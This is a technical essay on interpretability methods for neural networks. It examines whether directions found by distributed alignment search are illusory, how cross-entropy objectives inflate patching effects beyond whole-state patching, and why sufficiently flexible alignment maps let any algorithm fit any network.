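The following calculation extends the comparison and appears in neither paper. Patching the toy network along a direction (v₁, v₂, v₃) of length 1 changes the output by (v₁ + v₃)(2v₂ + v₃) per unit of difference between the inputs. Whole-state patching changes it by 1. Infinitely many directions match the whole-state effect exactly, including these four:

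| Direction | What it is | Effect left without rescaling | Effect left with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | the third unit | 20% | 100% |
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | the sum of the first two units | 40% | 100% |
| (1, 0, 1)/√2 | the line along which the activation varies | 10% | 100% |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5 | the line of the output weights | 100% | 100% |

Without rescaling, the supposedly illusory sum keeps twice as much of its effect as the third unit does. The direction along which the activation varies keeps the least, although patching along it is the same as patching the whole state. With rescaling, all four directions pass, because the row space is a single line and every remainder lies on it. The test as its inventors define it therefore can't reject any of these directions, so the 20% figure doesn't show that it rejects a good one.

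There is a better argument for the same conclusion, which also appears in neither paper. The third unit is itself the sum of a disconnected and a dormant direction:

(0, 0, 1) = ⅓(1, −1, 2) + ⅓(−1, 1, 1)

The output weights map the first part to zero, the activation never varies along the second, and the two are at right angles. These parts differ from those of the illusory direction only in having unequal lengths, about 0.82 and 0.58. If being such a sum makes a direction an illusion, the third unit is an illusion too. The effect is also the same size for both directions, so its size can't distinguish them. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that this kind of illusion depends on how the effect arises, not on how large it is.

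In GPT-2 small, where the row space is much larger, a direction can fail the test even with rescaling, as the one in MLP layer 8 did. Makelov and colleagues ran a similar test on the direction that DAS had found in the residual stream. Later components together read every direction there, so they removed only the part that the three main name movers don't read. The patch then reduced the model's preference for the right name by 127.5%, compared with 140.7% before, so this direction, which they consider faithful, passed the test.

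Wu and colleagues also make the more general point, which seems right, that the directions along which a network's activations vary across inputs need not be at right angles to the null space of the next weight matrix. A large null-space part is therefore not a defect in itself. But if most of the effect of a direction in an MLP layer depends on null-space differences, the layer cannot ordinarily contribute that part of the effect.

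### Turning the axes

The toy network has a deeper problem, which Makelov and colleagues raise themselves. They describe the same hidden layer with three new axes at right angles to one another, the first of which is the illusory direction. On an input x, the network then looks like this:

| New axis | Value on input x | Output weight | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | 0.71x | 1.41 | carries the input to the output |
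| (−1, 1, −2)/√6 | −1.22x | 0 | disconnected |
| (−1, 1, 1)/√3 | 0 | 1.73 | dormant |

The weighted sum of the values is still x. But the illusory direction is now the one that ordinarily carries the signal, and the old third unit is a mixture of the disconnected and dormant axes.

Likewise, "green" and "grue" each looked contrived when defined in terms of the other. Here too, some facts are the same in both descriptions. Whichever axes one uses, a direction that the output weights map to zero is disconnected, and a direction along which the activation never varies is dormant. The choice of axes determines only which directions look basic and which look like combinations. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction between disconnected, dormant and faithful directions is "artificial" in the toy network, and say they use it only for exposition.

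They think real models are different, because a similar rotation there would have to mix numbers from different components. In GPT-2 small, the toy network's third unit corresponds to the residual stream, which carries the signal about name position, and the other two units correspond to directions inside MLP layer 8. There is no reason to treat the third unit separately in the toy network, but there might be one in GPT-2 because of its architecture.

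### Two subspaces that cancel

Keeping the components apart doesn't settle whether the direction is an illusion, because a rival reading needs only the MLP layer. Wu and colleagues rotate only the first two axes of the toy network by 45 degrees. The sum of the first two units then contributes x to the output, their difference contributes −x, and the third unit contributes x. On this description the network computes x − x + x, copying its input in two ways and subtracting one copy.

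In their view, more than one causal model correctly describes this network. The input could be aligned with the third unit or with the sum of the other two, and patching either one gives the predicted output. Testing more of the hidden layer could distinguish the two descriptions, because intervening on the second coordinate has different effects in the two sets of axes. For complex networks, though, they expect several fully correct descriptions to remain.

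This reading would mean that MLP layer 8 of GPT-2 small contains two subspaces that carry name position and have opposite effects on the output. Patching the whole layer changes both, so the effects cancel. Patching the trained direction changes only one, which reveals an effect that the cancellation had hidden. Makelov and colleagues take this possibility seriously, noting that researchers have found whole attention heads that work against other heads, for example by suppressing a word that the others promote. They also admit that explanations in terms of components don't automatically take priority over those in terms of subspaces, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of the true explanation of a network's behaviour.

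They still find cancellation the less likely reading, for three reasons. The first and best is that the trained direction doesn't depend on what the layer has learned, since DAS found an even stronger one in a layer with random weights. A defender of the cancelling subspaces would have to say that a random layer also represents name position, twice and with opposite signs. The word "represents" can be used that way, but then we can't learn anything about training from finding a representation.

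Their second reason is that strong features which almost exactly cancel are unlikely to be common. This counts against two independently learned mechanisms, since it would be a remarkable coincidence if training had given them equal and opposite effects. But it doesn't count against merely describing the layer as x − x, because two subspaces defined as the sum and the difference of a disconnected and a dormant direction cancel automatically.

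Third, if the general argument for these directions is correct, every MLP layer between two communicating components probably contains one. It would be surprising if all those layers were involved in the task, so at least some of the directions must be illusory. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning doesn't show which ones.

### Are components real boundaries?

The claim that such a direction is an illusion assumes that components like attention heads and MLP layers are meaningful boundaries for an explanation. Makelov and colleagues state this assumption openly. If a variable may combine numbers from any components, the rotated axes are as good as the original ones, and Makelov and colleagues agree that the claim then becomes much harder to defend.

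Their evidence is that models rely mainly on attention heads for tasks that manipulate text in the prompt, such as choosing between Mary and John, while MLP layers are involved in recalling facts and common word pairs. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction. For example, an attention head may bring "Golden Gate" to the position of "Bridge", where an MLP layer combines them into a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge.

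The evidence from attention heads counts against the premise. Wu and colleagues trained a direction for name position in each head of layer 8 separately, and each had an IIA of 0%. Heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as S-inhibition heads, reached less than 20% together, while the attention output of the whole layer reached about 48%. When the researchers left out one head at a time, heads 6 and 10 made the most difference, but the score kept rising as they put the others back. In the next layer, the strongest name mover also scored 0% alone, and it took up to 11 of the 12 heads to come close to the best score for the name itself. Some of the increase from adding heads may come from the larger space available to the search.

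Other methods also suggest that a single attention head can be too small a unit. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) reports that about 25% of the attention units it learned are spread over several heads. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) splits a model's weights into small components with specialised functions. In attention layers, these components usually span several heads, including those for a behaviour as simple as attending to the previous token. A head can also be too large a unit. *Beyond Components* (2025) breaks a single head into directions with distinct functions, such as marking which entity is salient and handling the start of a sequence.

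But these results concern boundaries between heads, mostly within one attention layer. The objection to the direction in MLP layer 8 requires only a boundary between that layer and the residual stream. Let r be the stream just before the layer adds its output, and h the layer's 3,072 hidden numbers. The stream afterwards is r + W_out h, plus a constant. Later layers receive only this total, so their computations don't depend on whether a change in it came from r or from h. Any real boundary must therefore lie in how the network produces r and h. A non-linear function produces each number in h separately, while r is a running sum of earlier outputs. The two can also fail separately, like the pigeon's eyes and skin, since the model still did the task well without MLP layer 8.

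That seems a good enough reason to keep the MLP layer separate from the signal that bypasses it. It favours the original axes over the rotated ones, but it doesn't exclude two cancelling subspaces within the layer. Excluding those depends on the random-weights result. Tanyel and Ayvaz agree that whole-state patching can't distinguish an illusion from latent structure, because it measures only how much of an effect the network itself produces.

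The effect of the patch is real, and "illusion" is a fair name only for the mistake of concluding from it that, on ordinary sentences, MLP layer 8 sends the name movers information about which name came first. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported case as "evidence of latent causal structure". That is accurate if "latent" means that the layer could send the signal if its activation were set in the right way, but a layer that has learned nothing could do the same.

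### Whether the evidence could mislead anyone

Wu and colleagues also doubt that the experiments found well-supported cases. In the name task, patching the MLP direction reversed the model's choice in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets about 91.6% of the sentences right. Several of them had found scores around 85% in earlier work on Alpaca, another language model, even on unfamiliar kinds of input. They interpret the 4.2% result as a failure to find any relevant structure. A researcher who relied on IIA would have discarded this direction and so would not have been deceived by it.

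The reply's experiments, however, support the view of Makelov and colleagues that a single component can matter even if it rarely changes the answer. A low IIA does not show that a component carries nothing relevant, since heads 6 and 10 of layer 8 each scored 0% alone, and both groups agree that these heads help produce the signal.

The other measure, the FLDD, also has a weakness, because it can be large when a patch hardly changes the model's output. Suppose the model gives the right name a probability of 50.5% and the wrong name 49.5%. If a patch lowers the right name's probability to 50.25%, the FLDD is about 50%, though the model's choice is the same and the probabilities have hardly changed. Wu and colleagues are right that the score can approach 100% in this way without a single reversal. An average above 100% also does not guarantee that most choices change. Patching along the direction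 in the residual stream that most strongly shifts the name movers' attention gave an average FLDD of 111.5% but reversed only 45.1% of choices.

In a typical sentence from the experiment, however, the patch cuts the odds the model assigns to the right name to about a fifth.

Wu and colleagues also object to comparing how widely the inputs are spread along the two parts of the direction, because activations can correlate strongly with a concept and have little or no effect on what the model does with it. But Makelov and colleagues make this same claim about the null-space part. They use the spread to show where the difference between the inputs comes from, and the patches to show what has an effect.

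The objection to the facts experiment is stronger. DAS is supposed to test a causal model of the task, but with a single pair of facts it can only test "return the other input's answer". Many directions would probably satisfy that model, so we learn little about how the network recalls facts by finding one. Makelov and colleagues partly accept the point in their 2024 version, noting that their results suggest the effect is strongest when a search overfits a small dataset.

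The name direction seldom changed the answer, and nobody tested the fact directions on other facts. So neither experiment shows a direction of this kind in an MLP layer that both reverses most answers and works on new inputs. A direction would have to do both to mislead a researcher who used IIA and a proper test set.

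## How the training objective selects directions with inflated effects

Patching a trained direction often changes a network's output more than patching the whole state that contains it. The direction in MLP layer 8 is an extreme case from the name task. In the same task, the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful also had a larger effect than its whole state (140.7% against 123.6%), and it reversed the model's choice in 74.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz point to the same pattern elsewhere. For example, a trained sentiment direction from *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) scored 109.8% on a scale where patching the whole layer scores 100%.

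If such scores measured how much of a variable the network carries at each place, a direction would carry more of the variable than the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz trace most of the excess to the objective that trained the direction. To separate the effect of training from what the network carries, they compare each trained direction with whole-state patching at the same place, which involves no training.

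### When a part exceeds the whole

Let z be the log odds that the network gives to the source input's answer over the base input's answer. Let Δ = a − b be the difference between the source and base activations at one place. Let w be the gradient of z, taken halfway between the two activations, so that a small movement v of the activation changes z by w·v. Tanyel and Ayvaz work to first order, which means treating this rule as if it also held for large movements. Whole-state patching moves the activation by Δ, so its effect is w·Δ. Patching along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d·Δ)d, so its effect is

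e(d) = (w·d)(d·Δ)

If we patch separately along each direction in an orthogonal basis, the changes add up to Δ, so their effects on the output add up to w·Δ. One direction therefore has a larger effect than the whole state exactly when the others together move the output in the opposite direction. For example, if one direction has three times the effect of the whole state, the others together have minus two times that effect.

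Patching along a direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state even when nothing in the state works against the variable. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a two-dimensional example. The inputs differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the gradient is w = (1, 1), so whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The direction halfway between Δ and w is d = (0.924, 0.383). Patching along d moves the activation by (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of 1.207. Patching along the direction perpendicular to d moves the activation by (0.146, −0.354), which has an effect of −0.207.

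The two inputs have the same second coordinate. The first patch raises that coordinate by 0.354, and the second patch lowers it by the same amount. The negative effect only reverses the first patch's change, so it isn't evidence of an opposing mechanism.

### The largest effect of a single direction

For one pair of inputs, some trigonometry gives the best direction. Let θ be the angle between Δ and w, and let d lie between them at an angle φ from Δ. (Any part of d outside their plane would be wasted.) Then

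e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ) = ½|w||Δ| (cos θ + cos(2φ − θ))

This is largest when φ = θ/2, midway between the two vectors, where it equals

½ (w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

If d points along Δ or w, its effect equals that of the whole state, and every direction strictly between them has a larger effect. When the whole-state effect is positive, the maximum effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ) times as large, where θ is the angle between Δ and w. This ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees.

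At 90 degrees, the whole state has no effect, but the best direction still does. In the example, changing the gradient to w = (0, 1) gives a whole-state effect of 0 and a maximum of ½. The first coordinate is now disconnected and the second is dormant, the combination Makelov and colleagues described. This case is at one end of a range, and in most of that range the state does carry the variable.

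For the toy network that copies its input through three hidden units, the formula gives a maximum of about 2.08 times the whole-state effect. Here w = (0, 2, 1) and, per unit of difference between the inputs, Δ = (1, 0, 1), so w·Δ = 1, |w||Δ| = √10 ≈ 3.16, and half their sum is about 2.08. The direction that reaches this maximum is roughly (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives the activation (3, 2.53, 4.26) and an output of about 9.3, although the source's output is only 5. A search that rewarded the largest output would choose this direction over both the third unit, which carries the input, and the illusory sum of the other two.

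In practice, the search must find one direction d for many pairs. Its average effect is dᵀMd, where M is the symmetric part of the average of wΔᵀ. The average effect of patching the whole state is the sum of M's eigenvalues, while the largest average effect of any single direction is M's largest eigenvalue. When the gradients of all pairs point the same way, the formula for one pair still holds, with averages in place of w and Δ. Otherwise, even the best single direction may have a smaller average effect than whole-state patching. For example, if Δ and w are both (1, 0) for one pair and both (0, 1) for another, whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each pair, but no single direction has an average effect above ½.

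### What different objectives reward

The network fixes the range of possible effects, and the loss determines where in that range a search ends up. Geiger and colleagues defined DAS for any differentiable loss, so researchers can choose which loss to use. Tanyel and Ayvaz classify objectives by what each requires of the patch's effect.

An effect-seeking objective keeps improving as the effect grows. The sentiment direction came from such an objective, with a loss of one minus the patching score. Makelov and colleagues also trained their name-position directions this way, minimizing the difference between the two names' logits when the two sentences had the names in opposite orders. Gradient descent on such a loss moves toward the directions with the largest effects. In an MLP layer whose whole-state effect is close to zero, such a direction can combine a disconnected part and a dormant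 part.

The usual loss for DAS is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the patched network gives to the source's answer. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) and a later benchmark, *MIB* (2025), both trained DAS this way to compare it with other methods. Cross-entropy reaches zero only when the patched network is certain of that answer. If the network gives its answer a probability of 90% on the source input, a patch that reproduces this probability has a loss of 0.105, while a patch that raises it to 99% has a loss of 0.010. Training therefore favours the second patch, even though it makes the network more confident than it was on the source input. Cross-entropy works much like an effect-seeking objective until it levels off near certainty.

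An objective with a target effect is lowest at that effect, so overshooting raises it too. Tanyel and Ayvaz use the squared difference between the patch's effect on each pair and the total effect, which is the change in z from replacing the whole input.

CDAS, a steering method that Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, also trains towards a target. They argue that objectives which maximise a probability make steering prone to overfitting. As Tanyel and Ayvaz describe it, CDAS patches activations just as DAS does but trains the direction to match the source run's probabilities for every possible next token. Its loss is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions and is zero when they are identical. In the example above, the loss would penalise a patch that raised the answer's probability to 99%, because the source run gives 90%. But matching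 a whole distribution is not the same as matching the average change in z, so the patch's effect can still be larger or smaller than the total effect.

Representation-only objectives do not depend on the effect of the patch. One such method subtracts the average activation for singular subjects from the average for plural ones, and another trains a linear classifier (a probe) to tell the two groups apart. If every pair differs along the same line, the difference of averages points along Δ, and patching along it has the same effect as patching the whole state.

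Arora and colleagues compared seven methods on 29 grammar tasks in the Pythia models, and DAS was the only one trained on the effect of its own patches. In the 1-billion-parameter model, DAS shifted the log odds by an average of 10.74, against 3.66 for the linear probe. They then replaced the correct answers with arbitrary words, so that a patch had to produce "dog" instead of "he" and "give" instead of "she". After they subtracted each method's score on these control tasks, DAS scored 3.34 and the probe 4.24. They suggest that access to the model's outputs explains much of DAS's lead.

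### Changing only the loss

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this explanation on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included grammatical agreement, sentiment, facts about cities and the name task. They began with the last state, which is the residual stream after the final layer at the last token. Only a normalisation step and the conversion to logits follow it, so patching this whole state has exactly the total effect. They trained single directions there with different losses, using the same three random starting points for each loss.

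Each task in each model counted as one case, and 1,168 cases had enough test data and a total effect clearly above zero. With cross-entropy, the DAS effect exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of these cases. The median DAS effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. With squared error, the median distance from the total effect was 3.0%. The median CDAS effect was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect in each model, though individual cases ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times.

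This is strong evidence that the loss causes the excess, because little else differed between the runs. Cross-entropy DAS gave much the same result after ten passes through the data as after one, so unfinished training doesn't explain the excess. The excess also doesn't seem to come from a second feature that reduces the whole-state effect. In some of the agreement tasks, the two subjects differed in both number and noun, such as "senators" and "minister", but when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the number, the DAS effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 cases.

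The geometry also predicts the size of the excess. In tasks with only two possible answers, the gradients of all pairs point in almost exactly the same direction at the last state. The median angle between this direction and the average change of state was 79.7 degrees, and at that angle the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times the total effect. The angle was computed from the training pairs before any search, and it predicted the largest effect a search could find with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6%, depending on the model. This range excludes Gemma-2-9B, which caps its logits.

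Some exceptions also fit the theory. When the name task used twenty different names, no single direction exceeded the total effect in any model, as expected when the pairs have different gradients. DAS did exceed it with subspaces of 16 or more dimensions. Almost all the other failures involved sentences where the base answer was "ever", to which the models gave a probability below 1%. Making an improbable word even less probable can greatly increase the log odds but hardly changes the cross-entropy loss.

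Testing on new inputs doesn't necessarily reveal the excess. Cross-entropy DAS exceeded the total effect in all 13 cases when tested on new sentence patterns in the two-name version of the name task. A test set can expose a direction that works only for particular training examples, but not an overshoot common to all the examples.

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a different pattern when the test sentences differed more from the training sentences. They studied questions and related constructions, such as "The man knows who the teacher liked", where the verb's object is missing because "who" stands for it. They trained DAS on some constructions and tested it on another. The DAS results did not carry over to sentences with new vocabulary and a new template, while the results of whole-activation patching stayed consistent.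 On the outputs of attention layers, DAS scored lower than whole-activation patching even with familiar vocabulary. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found a median of only 0.45 times the total effect on Kumon and Yanaka's out-of-distribution sentences. So cross-entropy produces an excess when the test pairs share enough of the geometry of the training pairs, but doesn't guarantee one otherwise.

The excess may not show up in accuracy either, because IIA doesn't measure the margin by which the predicted answer wins. In 317 of the 1,103 cases with an excess, DAS and whole-state patching both got every test pair right. In 555 cases DAS was significantly more accurate, so patching one direction produced the expected answer more often than the network did on the source inputs.

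### Inside the network

At earlier layers, the effect of whole-state patching at a single position is not known in advance. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured it in six models with up to 1 billion parameters, at every second layer and at the end of each region of the sentence, such as the subject or the verb. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the difference between the inputs reached. The excess was typically 0.14 times the total effect.

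Because a place might matter only in combination with another, they also measured how much each place added when patched together with one other region of the same layer, and used the larger figure. DAS still exceeded this stricter reference at 15,998 places.

At 4,630 places, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect even by the stricter measure. DAS still changed the output in the intended direction at 4,300 of these. Most of those effects were small, with a median of 0.04 times the total effect, but a tenth were above 0.43. A map based on DAS alone would mark these 4,300 places as carrying the variable.

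Much of the excess effect occurs through changes in attention. An attention head gives each earlier position a score and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. Raising a position's weight from 1% to 50% requires increasing its score by about 4.6. Patching the whole state may leave the score unchanged, because the inputs don't differ in anything the head uses to compute it. A direction that combines the difference between the inputs with what the head responds to can still raise the score, for the same geometric reason that it can raise the output. The patched position then has much more influence on the answer than it has when the model runs normally on either input.

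To measure this, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the state while holding all later attention weights at their values in the base run. This removed 58% of the total excess of DAS's effect over that of whole-state patching, but only 10% of the effect of whole-state patching. At the 4,300 places, it removed 75% of DAS's effect. The share removed varied by task and was much larger for words such as "any" that depend on an earlier "no" than for subject-verb agreement.

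Inside the network, the amount of excess also depends on the target of the loss. A squared error with the total effect as its target produced nearly as much excess as cross-entropy, because a single place usually accounts for only part of the total. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the whole-state effect of each place as the target, the trained effect stayed close to that value.

A direction can have an inflated effect without being trained. Outside the name task, patching along the difference of averages gave 0.88 times the summed whole-state effect, patching along the average gradient gave 0.93 times, and patching along the direction midway between them gave 2.11 times. Training with a loss that rewards large effects leads the search towards such directions.

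The first-order theory is less reliable here than at the last state. At 4,894 places, at least one trained direction exceeded the theoretical maximum, mostly through attention. But the comparison with whole-state patching doesn't depend on the theory, because both effects are measured by running the network.

### A check on the size of an effect

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting every learned effect in three steps:

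1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, including the comparison with one other region.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that the objective selected, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the place.
3. If whole-state patching has no clear positive effect but the learned direction does, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

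They also recommend repeating the learned patch with attention held fixed. The table shows the results of this check on Qwen2.5-0.5B. In all rows but the last, the model completes a film review that begins "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", and the source review replaces the two emotional words with negative ones. The last row uses a sentence about a doctor and a vaccination. Effects are given as multiples of the total effect.

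| Place | DAS | Whole state | Ratio | Share of DAS's effect lost when attention is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 3% |
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 8.5 | 89% |
| last state | 2.98 | 1 | 2.98 | 0% |
| "very", layer 12 | 0.49 | about 0 | none | 12% |

Judging by the DAS score at "cherished", the verb seems to carry most of the sentiment, but its whole state accounts for only a tenth of the total effect. A ratio below 1, as at "sweet" in layer 2, isn't evidence against a method, because a direction patched at one place may miss an effect that depends on two places.

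The check changes how to read the *CausalGym* ranking. DAS scored a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times as high as whole-state patching at each published model size, while the other methods rarely scored higher than whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the released code swapped the token positions of the base and source sentences, which affected 19 of the 29 tasks. Once this was corrected, the difference of averages and the probes came close to whole-state patching on those tasks, and DAS still scored above it.

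Whole-state patching supports some of the benchmark's conclusions. Arora and colleagues used DAS to follow the information that licenses "any" in sentences like "No farmer that contacted no guard has caught any", and concluded that it moves from "No" through "that" and "has" to the main verb. Whole-state patching has its largest effects along the same path. But at "No" in layers 6 to 8, DAS gives 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect, while whole-state patching gives at most 0.06 times.

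Whole-state patching is a limited reference because it measures only a net effect, so it can't rule out subspaces whose effects cancel. The stricter version adds only one other region, so it can miss an effect that depends on three regions together.

More importantly, as Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge, the check measures the size of a direction's effect, not whether the direction represents the variable. The toy network's illusory direction passes because its effect equals that of patching the whole state. The residual-stream direction for name position has a ratio of 1.14, although Makelov and colleagues had other evidence that the network uses it. Their direction in MLP layer 8 falls under the third step because patching the whole activation has no positive effect.

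Training toward a better target, the whole-state effect, doesn't remove this limit, because the loss is equally low for every direction that reproduces that effect on each pair. In the toy network, the loss is as low for the illusory sum as for the third unit.

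## When the map is flexible enough, any algorithm fits any network

DAS only rotates activations, so it can't find a variable that a network stores nonlinearly. That is a good reason to try more flexible maps, but a flexible enough map can give a perfect score for a variable that the network doesn't compute.

### When an algorithm describes a network

A high IIA is supposed to show that a network implements an algorithm. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if there is a translation between their states under which matching interventions have matching results. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

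τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, i is an intervention on the network, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and translating the resulting state must give the same state as running the algorithm with the matching intervention.

In their example, a network computes whether two pairs of inputs are both matched or both mismatched. Two of its hidden units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), which are equal only when x₁ = x₂. The translation therefore sets the variable "the first pair matches" to "true" when these units are equal. Overwriting both units with their values from another input affects the network's answer exactly as setting the variable to its value for that input affects the algorithm's answer.

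Here the variable occupies two particular units. For a variable spread over many units, researchers first apply an alignment map φ, an invertible function from the activation to the same number of new coordinates, and assign some of these coordinates to each variable. They then patch those coordinates and undo the map. DAS does this with a rotation as φ, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require a rotation or favour any set of coordinates. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction carries over to any reversible redescription of the network, provided one translates the interventions too.

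Early accounts of computation in the philosophy of mind had a similar problem. They held that a physical system computes something if some mapping matches the system's successive states to the computation's. "Triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this condition was too easy to satisfy. Some responded by requiring the causal relations among the system's parts to match as well. Causal abstraction is a precise version of that requirement, but even this version is too easy to satisfy if any mapping is allowed.

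### The theorem and a small example

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, with no limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that meets five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
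3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would produce it.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The theorem covers patches whose values come from running the network on real inputs, including runs that were themselves patched. The paper proves that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1, ignoring rounding.

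Goodman's colour words provide a small example. A network receives two numbers describing an object. The first is 1 if the object is green and 0 if it is blue, and the second is 1 if someone examines it before the date t ("early") and 0 if not ("late"). The hidden layer stores the two numbers unchanged, and the network answers "green" if the first is above 0.5.

Another algorithm reaches the same answers by first computing whether the object is grue and then using the date to recover the colour. A grue object is green if the date is early and blue if it is late, and a bleen object is the reverse. Nothing in the network computes grue, but an alignment map can make this algorithm fit the network perfectly.

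We number the objects 1 to 4, and φ sends the hidden state of object n to the pair (n, n). The first coordinate stands for grue. Patching it from source s into base b produces the pair (s, b). If s and b differ, no object produces this pair, so we can choose which hidden state it corresponds to. We choose one whose first number gives the algorithm's answer. The second number, 10s + b, only keeps the states distinct. The table shows the hidden state after each patch.

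| Base | Source 1: green, early (grue) | Source 2: green, late (bleen) | Source 3: blue, early (bleen) | Source 4: blue, late (grue) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: green, early | (1, 1) | (0, 21) | (0, 31) | (1, 41) |
| 2: green, late | (0, 12) | (1, 0) | (1, 32) | (0, 42) |
| 3: blue, early | (1, 13) | (0, 23) | (0, 1) | (1, 43) |
| 4: blue, late | (0, 14) | (1, 24) | (1, 34) | (0, 0) |

Suppose the base is object 4 and the source is object 3, both blue. The source is bleen and the base is late, so the algorithm predicts "green". The patched state is (1, 34), and the network outputs "green" for it. Without patching, the network outputs "blue" for both objects, and it would still output "blue" if we copied the whole hidden state. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 16 patches, so the IIA is 100%. The match comes entirely from the table, which we filled in using the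 algorithm's predictions.

The general proof works similarly. It uses new coordinates, each of which identifies the input by itself. Any patch that mixes two different inputs then produces a combination that no single input produces, and the map can send that combination to any unused activation that gives the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused activations because the combinations are countable, while each answer has uncountably many activations. This is because a small enough change to an activation that clearly favours an answer leaves the answer unchanged. Repeating this layer by layer completes the proof, which requires only that the network keep its inputs distinct and have some activation for every answer.

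### What trained maps find

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training would find it or that it would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by training maps of different flexibility. The simplest used individual neurons, the next used rotations as in DAS, and the most flexible were reversible neural networks with up to ten layers.

They first trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 units to do the matching task almost perfectly, with each object represented by four random numbers. With rotations, the IIA for an algorithm that computes the two matches separately was much lower in the third layer than in the earlier ones, which suggests that the variables are easiest to find early in the network. With the flexible maps, the IIA was close to 100% in every layer, so it no longer indicated where the variables were. The flexible maps also reached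 an IIA of more than 80% in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

A second task gives stronger evidence because the researchers knew which algorithm the network used. Each input contains three pairs of objects. Let P, Q and R stand for the first, second and third pair matching. Two algorithms always give the same answer on this task. The first has the variables "P and Q" and "Q and R", and answers "true" if either holds. The second has the variables "Q" and "P or R", and answers "true" if both hold. The researchers trained a network to hold the first algorithm's variables in chosen neurons of its second layer. In that layer, rotations gave an IIA close to 100% for the first algorithm and about 75% for the second. When they trained a network on the second algorithm instead, rotations again gave a higher IIA for the right algorithm, with about 65% for the other.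 With flexible maps, both algorithms had an almost perfect IIA in both networks.

The third experiment tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on choosing between names like Mary and John. The variable recorded which of the two names was repeated. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but the researchers found flexible maps that aligned the algorithm with models of every size. In models with random weights, the IIA was 100%.

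The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover these random models. They can still get a perfect score because almost every patch changes the activation, which lets the map change the answer. Only a patch that leaves the activation unchanged, such as one from an input into itself, has to give the network's original answer.

As the largest model trained, less flexible maps could reach perfect IIA. The model began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. An eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout, even before training, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Rotations came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

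### Why the maps work on new inputs

These scores come from test inputs that the maps had not seen, on which a lookup table should fail. In the name task, the maps succeeded partly because the new test sentences reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, they could not align the algorithm with the random 410-million-parameter model, even with complex maps. In the trained model, the flexible map was still perfect and the rotation scored fairly high. The map for the random model had probably learned something about particular names, while the trained model represented the order of the names in a way that did not depend on which names they were.

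The map has probably learned part of the matching task. Shared names can't explain its success there, because every object is a fresh set of random numbers. A random layer preserves its inputs in scrambled form, and the map, a ten-layer network trained on 1.28 million patches, can learn to compare them. This would also explain why a third algorithm, which copies the whole first object before comparing anything, stayed near 50% even with flexible maps in a trained network. The map for that algorithm scored no more than 55% on its own training patches when trained on the full set, but over 99% when trained on only 1,000, presumably because it memorised them.

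A test set therefore rules out a map that memorised the answers, but not one that computes the variable itself. The choice of test set also matters, because new sentences with familiar names were too easy a test.

### How much flexibility to allow

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A map restricted to rotations or other linear functions may miss variables that a network really uses, but lifting the restriction makes the score meaningless. They know of no principled compromise.

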